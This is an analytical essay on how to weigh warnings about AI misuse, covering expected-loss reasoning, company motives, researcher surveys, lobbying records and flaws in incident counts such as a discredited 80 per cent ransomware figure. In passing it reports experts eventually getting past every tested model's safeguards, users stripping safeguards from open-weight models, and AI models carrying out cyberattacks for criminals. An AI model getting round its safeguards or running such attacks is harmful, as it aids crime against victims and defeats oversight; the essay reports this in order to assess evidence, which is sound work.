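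Bengio made a similar comparison in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, saying that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block them. The institute's results on safeguards are more mixed. For some kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as to get past those of a model released six months earlier. Those safeguards improved faster than the models themselves, but the experts eventually found weaknesses in every system they tested.

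### What the developers say

AI developers make much the same argument, though they have products to sell. Dario Amodei warned in a September essay that advancing AI could fuel cyberattacks and bioterrorism, according to Blanchette and Vaast's *Cyber attacks?* (2026).

Bengio and colleagues record how three companies explained the extra safeguards against biological misuse on their 2025 models. OpenAI called its safeguards a "precautionary approach" and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that its models could give novices meaningful help. Anthropic said it had not found definitive evidence of a dangerous level of ability in its tests of Claude Opus 4, but could not rule out finding it with further testing. Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning under the company's safety rules.

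These statements are more modest than the headlines about them. "We could not rule it out" reflects the limits of the test as well as the model, and a company that tested carelessly could say the same, so the statement is consistent with either a serious danger or none. The extra safeguards are better evidence of sincerity, since they cost money and annoy some legitimate customers.

### A one-in-a-thousand chance

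The case for acting early doesn't require disaster to be likely. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that someone uses AI to kill a million people. The expected loss is an average of 1,000 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody would die this way. A safeguard that halved the chance would save an average of 500 lives a year. On this reasoning, a government should value it as highly as a road-safety measure that saves 500 lives every year.

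Governments already plan for some unlikely disasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the examples of a crisis over Taiwan and an attack like that of September 11, 2001, and says both require comprehensive planning even if officials consider them improbable.

Critics object that nobody has measured the 0.1 per cent. If the true figure is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 10,000 deaths a year, and if it is 0.001 per cent, the loss is 10. Someone who wants a large answer can also imagine a larger disaster, since even a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths gives an expected loss of 1,000. With freely chosen numbers, the same method can justify almost any rule or its repeal. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that AI restrictions will prevent the discovery of a medicine that would have saved a million people, the restrictions also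 cause an expected 1,000 deaths a year.

Even an accurate probability would not be enough to justify a particular rule, because a rule saves nobody unless it reduces the danger, however large the expected loss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that an official who is given a forecast that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance.

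### Narrowing the estimate

Defenders of the reasoning reply that researchers can break the probability into parts and measure some of them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the share that succeed and the severity of each success. If there were one serious attempt every ten years, with a 1 per cent chance of success and a million deaths if it succeeded, the expected loss would be 1,000 deaths a year. If AI raised the chance of success to 3 per cent, it would add 2,000 expected deaths a year.

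Experiments can measure parts of the success rate. The UK institute found, for example, that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. Making a weapon takes much more than a plan, but before the trial people could only guess how much AI would help even with planning.

This reply answers only part of the objection, because there are limits to what researchers can learn this way. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic trial might break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. As with fraud, experiments also can't measure the number of attempts. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* rates the effects it expects with phrases such as "realistic possibility",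 which are honest but hard to use in calculations.

### The prevention problem

The prevention problem is that successful safeguards remove the most obvious evidence that they were needed. If 50 people a year asked chatbots for help with a mass poisoning, and safeguards stopped all those who would otherwise have succeeded, there would be no poisonings in the news. Someone who knew only this could reasonably conclude that the danger was invented and call for the safeguards to be removed, and might not discover the mistake until people had died.

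A related mistake is to assume that the future can't be worse than the past. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call this the "Lucretius problem". They think the main obstacle for analysts of AI risk is that they have not imagined many of the possible disasters, and so cannot assign probabilities to them. They propose that analysts systematically invent and refine scenarios.

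Records of blocked attempts can help explain why little harm has been seen. Stiefel finds it encouraging that Anthropic reported detecting and disrupting each of its cases, and he thinks the risks are manageable as long as safeguards keep up with the technology. But blocking an attempt doesn't always prevent harm, because some of the people Anthropic stopped would have failed anyway, and others may have then used a different model.

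The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that the charity identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It attributes this to a period in which developers did not consistently build safeguards into their systems, and says that society "cannot afford to wait until harms have already escalated before acting".

The comparison supports the charity's view, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Video models improved greatly over the same period, so part of the rise would probably have happened even if most companies had been careful. Europol adds that offenders often make such material with offline models trained on real abuse images, which no company's filter can stop.

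### What could count against the warnings

People who warn of disaster may also be tempted to use the prevention problem as an excuse. If a disaster happens, they were right, and if none happens, they can say the safeguards worked. A warning is untestable if no period without a disaster could count against it. A hoax theory that treats every new incident as part of the conspiracy has the same defect.

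How much a decade without a disaster counts against a warning depends on how likely the warning said a disaster was. If the chance were 20 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without a disaster would be only 11 per cent, so a quiet decade would be strong evidence against the claim. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of a quiet decade is 99 per cent, so it would be almost no evidence either way. *UK Appointee Warns Rogue AIs Could Recruit Terrorists*, by Harrison Dupré, quotes Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, as saying that AI-enabled attacks "are probably round the corner". Hall gave neither a probability nor a date, so no quiet year could prove him wrong.

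Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) offer clearer tests in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI may occur. To their credit, these predictions could show that their understanding is wrong. But the predictions can be checked only after such an attack, so they can't help someone who doubts that one is coming.

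The Internet Watch Foundation wants the law to require developers to test, before release, whether people could adapt a model to produce child sexual abuse material. A model can pass or fail such a test before anyone is harmed by its release. The British government has proposed letting approved bodies run these tests, but the charity points out that the proposal would allow testing without requiring it.

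*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends deciding in advance which observable events should make governments change their plans. Its examples concern AI's abilities, such as completing software projects that last several weeks. For misuse, a government could commit to relaxing a rule if trials repeatedly found no uplift, or to tightening it if confirmed attacks rose above a set level.

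Open-weight models provide a further test of the warnings, because users can remove the safeguards that might explain why few serious harms have been recorded. The UK institute put these models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. If that gap held, people could download models about as capable as those that worried developers in 2025 by the end of August 2026. A few years without frequent, serious harm would then be evidence against predictions that such models would soon cause it without safeguards. But a claim that the yearly chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand could still be right after a century without one.

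## What a company's motive can show about its warnings

David Sacks and Yann LeCun treat Anthropic's commercial interests as a reason to doubt its warnings. People who think the warnings are justified reply that a danger is the same whoever describes it. Which side is right about a particular warning depends mostly on whether outsiders can check it.

### The genetic fallacy

Someone who judges a claim false because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here refers to origins). A locksmith who says a door has a weak lock may hope to sell a new one, but that motive doesn't affect whether the lock is weak. The owner can check by asking a friend to try to pick it.

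If readers can check every step of an argument, they can judge it without knowing the author's finances. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model can't distinguish a phishing email from a legitimate one would be just as strong no matter who had funded it.

A company's motives matter when readers have only its testimony for a claim. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic can see the biology requests it says it blocked, for example, so readers have to judge how reliable its account is. For the same reason, courts let lawyers ask whether a witness was paid.

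Many warnings about misuse combine claims that outsiders can check with claims they can't. Browser makers could confirm the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, but outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for why it withheld the model. A profit motive is also a better reason to suspect a company of leaving things out than of making them up. Inventing a crime could ruin a company that is about to sell shares, while choosing which true stories to publish carries little risk.

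### How far a warning should change a belief

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that some danger is real. Suppose also that a company that profits from alarm would warn of the danger 90 per cent of the time if it were real, and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 300, and the company would warn in 270 of them. It would also warn in 420 of the 700 cases where the danger was not real. Of the 690 warnings, 270 would be correct, so a warning should raise the outsider's estimate from 30 to about 39 per cent.

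Now an independent body investigates each warning. It finds a danger 80 per cent of the time when there is one and 20 per cent of the time when there isn't, so it would confirm 216 of the 270 correct warnings and 84 of the 420 false ones. Of the 300 warnings it confirmed, 72 per cent would be correct, so its agreement should raise the belief that a warning is correct to 72 per cent.

| What the outsider has heard | Chance that the danger is real |
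|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| The company warns | 39% |
| The company warns and the independent body agrees | 72% |
| The company warns and the independent body finds no danger | 14% |
| The company says nothing | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to real cases. How much a warning should count depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 1.5 for the company and 4 for the independent body. If the company warned 90 per cent of the time whether or not the danger was real, its warning would leave the belief at 30 per cent. A warning should lower the belief only if the company warns more often when there is no danger than when there is one, which would be strange even for a dishonest company. A company's motive can therefore make its warning worthless as evidence, but it can hardly ever make the warning evidence against the danger.

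The rise to 72 per cent also requires the second body to have its own evidence. If it relied on the company's data, it might agree 80 per cent of the time when the danger was real and 60 per cent of the time when it was not. Its agreement would raise belief in the danger only to 46 per cent. An evaluator's findings help the public only if somebody publishes them. ABC News reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a little-known federal agency, already evaluates some of the large companies' models.

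### Alexander's case against a plot

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) contends that the companies' leaders mean what they say. He rejects the advertising, distraction and regulatory capture theories as "clearly false", arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

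Alexander's outside experts include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with LeCun. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 per cent. Alexander writes that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, which was true of Hinton only after he resigned.

Warnings are more likely to be sincere when people gave up money to issue them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Few people would give up that much to spread a fear they thought was nonsense. Their sacrifices are much weaker evidence that the fear is correct.

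Alexander relies mainly on Dario Amodei for evidence of the leaders' early views. Amodei took part in a 62-page debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would work with an international body similar to NATO. Amodei's call in 2026 for slower development resembles what he wanted then. Because he was already discussing the dangers 13 years before that call, he is unlikely to have invented the fear to sell shares.

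This record is more about loss of control than misuse. Amodei co-wrote the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, which warned of misuse, but he already worked for an AI company by then. The evidence in Alexander's essay therefore can't show that Amodei worried about hackers or biological weapons before he had a stake in the industry.

The argument that the plot would be dumb has some force, but executives sometimes adopt bad plans.

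Executives' private statements would be better evidence. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote when he resigned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post. He said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears when speaking to the press. This is one man's account, but he was attacking both companies at the time and had little reason to make them look honest.

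### What researchers say in surveys

Alexander also cites a 2024 survey in which the research project AI Impacts questioned 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. He writes that more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and that 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the number of respondents and that they had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts calls the survey the largest of its time, although its own survey a year earlier had 2,778 respondents.

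*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier survey in detail. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the question's wording. Only 15 per cent of the people invited took part. About 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so campaigners probably did not dominate the sample, but most answers came from people who had not studied the question closely.

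Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to how AI Impacts framed its survey questions, and they link the focus on extinction to effective altruism. They have some reason for suspicion, because the survey was partly funded by Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in Weiss-Blatt's account of the "Doomer Industrial Complex". But Grace and colleagues published all the questions and the anonymised answers, so readers can check for bias instead of inferring it from who funded the survey.

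A 2022 study asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38 per cent among "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 3 per cent among AI experts and 4.75 per cent among specialists in existential risk. The specialists may know more than the others, or they may have chosen their careers because they were already worried.

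None of these figures measures concern about misuse. The extinction question groups an AI that escapes control with a terrorist's engineered virus, and it does not cover fraud. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey with the same limitation, in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the most advanced AI development.

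*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is a better source on misuse. In mid-2024, O’Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers, 77 per cent of whom worked at universities or research organisations, what one thing worried them most. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, while 3.4 per cent named existential risk. Another 9.9 per cent gave answers that O’Donovan and colleagues classed as "misuse", which they define as incorrect or inappropriate use. One of those answers, about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", sounds like deliberate harm, so the figure for malicious use may be too low.

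The two sets of results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more about something criminals are already doing.

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers in companies with those elsewhere. Those in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 per cent against 4 per cent). This is some evidence against the claim that warnings are mainly a way to sell AI, since company researchers might then be expected to sound the most alarmed. But researchers do not write a company's press releases, and only about 5 per cent of those invited completed the survey.

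In late 2025, the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranked weapons and cyberattacks, a category that covers people using AI to cause harm, among the five most severe of 24 risks. They saw a greater than 10 per cent chance that, even with sensible precautions, it would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the results. A bank has reasons to worry about hackers, but they differ from an AI developer's reasons for warning about them.

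These surveys make it hard to believe that the companies invented the worry about misuse. But they don't provide hundreds of independent confirmations, because many respondents will have read the same threat reports and news stories. As the calculation above shows, a second opinion adds little when it relies on the first.

### What sincerity leaves open

Alexander's evidence is strong against the idea that company leaders made up their fears, but weaker against the charge of regulatory capture, because sincere people can still write rules that favour themselves.

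According to Fortune (2026), Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival will act as responsibly. Anyone who believes that theory has an honest reason to think that a rule that helps Anthropic also helps everyone else.

The same belief can justify weakening a promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* gives the argument that a company that kept such promises alone would fall behind while doing little to reduce the overall risk. It also describes a vicious cycle in which weaker promises speed up development, which puts pressure on companies to weaken them further. A company that never meant its promise would have dropped it too, so outsiders can't learn much from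 the decision about whether Anthropic was sincere. The decision does show that they shouldn't rely on voluntary promises once keeping them would put a company at a disadvantage.

Slowing every company at once would avoid this problem. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to do this. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their proposal would address the race they describe, but if it slowed every company equally, it would also keep today's leaders ahead.

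### What the companies lobbied for

The leading developers' record mostly does not match the claim that they wanted regulation to shut out competitors. If they did, they should have supported demanding rules, opposed exemptions for small firms, and paid to elect politicians who would pass such laws.

In 2022, OpenAI argued to European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high-risk" in themselves under the European Union's planned AI Act. TIME reported this in June 2023, a month after Sam Altman asked the US Senate for regulation. The final act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the most powerful ones. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, while Meta refused. Meta's refusal is only weak evidence that closed developers were accepting rules an open-weight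 competitor could not accept, because Mistral also releases open-weight models.

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a clearer test. The 2024 bill would have required safety plans from developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold that exempted nearly all start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked legislators to limit the state's power to act before a disaster. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company was not certain. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

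OpenAI, Google and Meta behaved like ordinary companies that dislike expensive rules. Anthropic's motive is harder to infer. If it had wanted to burden its rivals, it would probably have asked for a stronger bill, but a company seeking a reputation for responsibility with little sacrifice might have done what Anthropic did.

Anthropic then supported the milder SB 53, although its revenue was far above the law's $500 million threshold by the time it took effect in January 2026.

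The AI industry was also divided in its political spending. Leading the Future, a political action committee (a group that raises money to influence elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. If the industry had a single plan to capture its regulators, it would not normally fund both sides.

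This record is still compatible with self-interest. OpenAI could gain a reputation for caution from its warnings while its president helped fund opponents of strict rules. Much of the lobbying, like Anthropic's leaked draft bill, looks more like an attempt to keep regulation light than to shut out competitors. A company might lobby this way if it didn't believe its own warnings, or if it believed them but trusted itself more than it trusted legislators.

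### Who gains from dismissing the risk

The people who dismiss the warnings have interests too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia plays down the danger, and a slowdown would hurt the company's chip sales. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. Makers of open-weight models benefit when legislators don't restrict downloads, and Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as a presidential adviser. Alexander points out that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. This aside invites readers to judge LeCun by his interests, though Alexander tells them in the rest of the essay not to judge Amodei that way.

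The earlier calculation also applies to denials. Suppose a chipmaker would call a danger exaggerated 90 per cent of the time when it was not real and 60 per cent of the time when it was. Its denial should lower a reader's belief that the danger is real only slightly, from 30 per cent to about 22 per cent. A reader who ignores Anthropic's warning because of the company's motive but accepts Nvidia's reassurance is taking motive into account for only one of the two companies.

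Alexander's tests also suggest that some sceptics are sincere. LeCun was dismissing predictions of catastrophe by 2023, before he had his own company, though he worked for Meta at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor are academics who had no chip business to protect when they formed their sceptical view. They also admitted in September 2026 that they had underestimated AI hacking, which a paid advocate would have little reason to do.

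Both sides have interests, so outsiders have reason to look for evidence that neither controls, such as a victim's own records or a trial conducted by people with nothing to sell.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale, a group of scientists, lawyers, campaigners and business people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the signatories "a rare coalition". The statement accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it. It also said the company had used its safety reputation to court investors, weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

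Many of the signatories think the danger is real. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, signed a month after he put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI catastrophe, also signed. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) treats the danger of AI that can build itself as a point of agreement among experts. These signatories think Anthropic's warnings make its conduct worse.

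Other signatories want AI to develop faster. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, singles out Guillaume Verdon, who promotes rapid development under the name Beff Jezos, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Verdon and Irving both distrust Anthropic but view the danger of AI very differently, so distrust of the company does not show what someone thinks about AI.

Some signatories would also benefit if Anthropic lost influence. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Musk's xAI, now runs another AI company. Readers can discount their signatures for the same reason they discount Anthropic's warnings. The statement gives no example of self-serving regulation, though the leaked draft bill would be a plausible one.

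The signatories were mainly concerned with self-improving AI, but people who distrust Anthropic can also be concerned about misuse. An article on the AI Now Institute's website quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the research group's chief AI scientist, who thinks Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm AI can do now. She says the company is dropping the "veneer of safety" it used to market itself. The article also reports that people have used Claude in fraud schemes, in attempts to create malware and, according to cybersecurity researchers, to steal data from the Mexican government. If Khlaaf is right that the safety was only a veneer, there is more reason to worry about such cases.

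## How AI misuse is counted, and where the counts mislead

Nobody keeps a full record of AI misuse. AI developers publish some of the misuse they detect on their own services, and security firms describe attacks on their customers. A few projects collect published reports into incident databases, while police forces and hotlines count the reports they receive from people and companies. Most of the people who produce these figures have some stake in them.

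| Source | What it covers | What it leaves out | Who gains from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' threat reports | Activity on the developer's own service | Other companies' models, downloaded models, and users who were never caught | The developer, which looks vigilant and shows how capable its models are |
| Security firms' reports | Attacks on the firm's customers | Everyone else, and usually what the attacker typed into a model | The firm, which sells protection |
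| Incident databases | Events that somebody published | Events that nobody published | The compilers, who gain attention and influence |
| Police and hotline statistics | What victims and companies reported | Crimes that nobody noticed or reported | Agencies that want money or powers |

An AI developer can read a criminal's prompts, which are the best evidence that AI played a part, but may never learn what the victims lost. A security firm may find malware on a customer's computer without the prompts that produced it, so it has to infer AI use from clues such as the style of the code comments.

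Analysts can also misread what they find. Researchers at New York University built a prototype of AI-powered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It doesn't work outside a laboratory, but security analysts mistook it for real malware, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

### What a threat report can show

Anthropic chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were unusual, so readers cannot use them to calculate the rate of misuse or to tell whether it is rising. Calculating a rate would require a count of all misuse cases, including ordinary ones, and a measure of how much people used Claude over the same months.

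The selection also affects what the cases seem to have in common. Anthropic writes that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in its report. But operations run by AI are more novel than ones in which a criminal asked a chatbot to tidy up some code, so they were more likely to be included. The finding therefore doesn't mean that most criminals who misuse Claude let it run their attacks.

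Even the number of cases means little, because cases differ so much in size. In one, an extortionist broke into a single software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

Anthropic has also published something closer to a count, an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This is a broader sample, but it still contains only people the company caught, and one person can open many accounts. If the number doubled next year, the cause could be more misuse, more customers or better detection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that figures from OpenAI and Anthropic change with the companies' spending on detection and include harms the companies prevented.

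Some misuse also appears to come from honest customers. According to the September report, one attacker stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious hacking on its newest models could mean that the safeguards work or that they missed something.

A threat report is much stronger when someone else has seen the same activity. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had already described, in July 2026, how a Russian group stole data and spread malware through hotel wifi. Microsoft's account came from its own investigation, so it is stronger support for Anthropic's report than any number of newspaper articles about that report.

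### 289 reported attacks

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter about security and AI, built a database to find out how much attackers really use AI (*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, 2026). The database, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), at hackingincidents.ai, listed 289 reported attacks up to November 17, 2026.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attack work itself |
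|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

Miessler grades the attacks in the database by the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI. An attack is "confirmed" if the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says AI was involved and has evidence such as usage logs or recovered prompts. It is "strong" if a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as code that a model seems to have written. It is "suspected" if AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own boast. The database has 146 confirmed attacks, 110 strong and 33 suspected.

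An attack can be graded "confirmed" on the basis of one provider's statement about its own service. Of the 289 attacks, only 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 are known only through another incident database. The grade alone therefore doesn't give a reader who doubts Anthropic's account of a case an independent check.

The definition of an attack is also broad. The list includes break-ins to computer networks, a romance scam that used AI images of Brad Pitt, and a failed attempt to impersonate Ferrari's chief executive with a cloned voice. If a newspaper accurately reported 289 AI-assisted attacks, readers could wrongly assume that all of them were successful hacks.

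The database's total for 2026 was already more than twice that of 2025, with six weeks of the year left. If there were 800 real attacks in each year, and the share that somebody noticed and published rose from 10 to 22 per cent, the database would show 80 attacks in the first year and 176 in the second. It would show 80 and 177 if the published share stayed at 10 per cent while real attacks rose from 800 to 1,770. Readers can't tell from the yearly totals which of these happened, and the truth is probably a mixture. Miessler's site warns that its counts show "what got noticed and written up".

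A single announcement can also raise the total. Five of the 27 attacks in 2024 involve state-linked groups that used ChatGPT, and all five are dated to February, the month OpenAI announced that it had closed the groups' accounts.

The rise in attacks that AI partly carried out itself is harder to explain by publicity. Such attacks went from none of the 27 in 2024 to 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. More interest in AI hacking generally would have increased reports of the other attacks too. Publishers prefer autonomous attacks because they make better stories, so the 45 per cent share for 2026 is probably too high for attacks as a whole. But that preference would have been at least as strong in 2024, when an AI running its own attack would have been major news. The rise is very likely real, though its size is unknown.

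### People and machines that sort the news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor work quite differently, but both cover all kinds of AI harm, including accidents and discrimination, so neither is a count of misuse alone.

Human editors run the AI Incident Database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm, and requires at least one published report of it. By 2025 the database had 1,140 incidents and the OECD's monitor was adding about 330 reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

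The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost entirely automated. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then identify "incidents", in which AI led to actual harm, and "hazards", in which it plausibly could have. If the articles about an event point to different labels, the event gets the most common one. The software adds new articles to an event for up to four days, and later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. This could split a story such as the Hugging Face breach, whose cause came out five days after the first announcement. The OECD doesn't verify the articles. Its description of the method also gives two different figures for the monitor's output, around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and an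 average of 30 in another.

| | AI Hacking Incidents | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Attacks and scams that used AI | All AI harms and near harms | All AI harms and hazards |
| Sources | Published reports by providers, security firms, governments and the press | Published reports, mainly news | News articles |
| Who decides what counts | Miessler's site, with a grade for the evidence | Human editors | Language models |
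| Main weakness | Most attacks have only one independent publisher | One entry may be a single event or a long campaign | Duplicates and unverified articles |

Human editors have trouble deciding what one incident is. Paeth and colleagues describe Russian disinformation campaigns that include many separate acts but that journalists cover as one continuing story. Their database has one entry for a deepfake of Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, and another for an entire campaign to weaken Western support for Ukraine. Each counts as one incident, so their total doesn't mean much.

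Duplicates can also inflate an automated count. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. Their search concerned chatbot failures, but the same software sorts stories about misuse.

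Mengesha and colleagues also show why totals need to be compared with use. They estimated that harmful chatbot conversations of this kind in the United States rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which people sought such support rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60 to 33 per cent. A campaigner could therefore truthfully say that harm had increased, while a company could truthfully say that conversations had become safer on average. The estimates are rough and apply OpenAI's figures to all chatbots.

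Incident databases don't corroborate one another when they rely on the same source. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists 34 reports of that incident. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) treats it as an incident because press articles described successful breaches, which the journalists had learned about from Anthropic. The 34 reports and two database entries therefore add almost no evidence to Anthropic's own account, though the campaign may have happened exactly as described. A tracker at MIT has the same problem because it uses a language model to reclassify the AI Incident Database's reports.

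The OECD is fairly open about what its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* measures. It describes the tool as a monitor of "media discourse" and notes that incidents have received more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a working paper based on the monitor, compares how much of the coverage each theme receives. These are reasonable uses of news data, but the monthly totals are misleading when presented as a measure of how dangerous AI has become.

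### The 80 per cent ransomware figure

In April 2025, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a cybersecurity company, wrote in a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, and the paper urged executives to adopt AI-enabled defences.

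The figure came from 2,811 recorded attacks, of which the paper attributed 2,272 to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". It then listed eight gangs with the number of attacks by each, from 815 by LockBit to 74 by FunkSec. Those eight numbers add up to exactly 2,272, so the paper evidently counted every attack by any gang it had classed as using AI, whether or not anyone had found AI in the attack itself.

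The evidence about the gangs was sometimes poor as well. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cited a web page headlined with the claim that the gang was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a prediction about the year after the period studied. For FunkSec, it cited a security firm's research into the gang's use of AI. If FunkSec were the only gang on the list that used AI, and had used it in every attack, the share of attacks using AI would be 2.6 per cent. The paper also gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both date from 2017 and spread by ordinary automation.

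The claim grew stronger with each restatement. The paper's table referred to attacks by gangs that use AI, but its summary referred to attacks that AI "drives". In September 2025, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security news site, that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic came from comprehensive real-world data.

Security researcher Kevin Beaumont dismissed the paper's findings as nearly complete nonsense, and fellow researcher Marcus Hutchins mocked its methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that MIT Sloan removed the paper from its website that autumn and said a revised version was coming.

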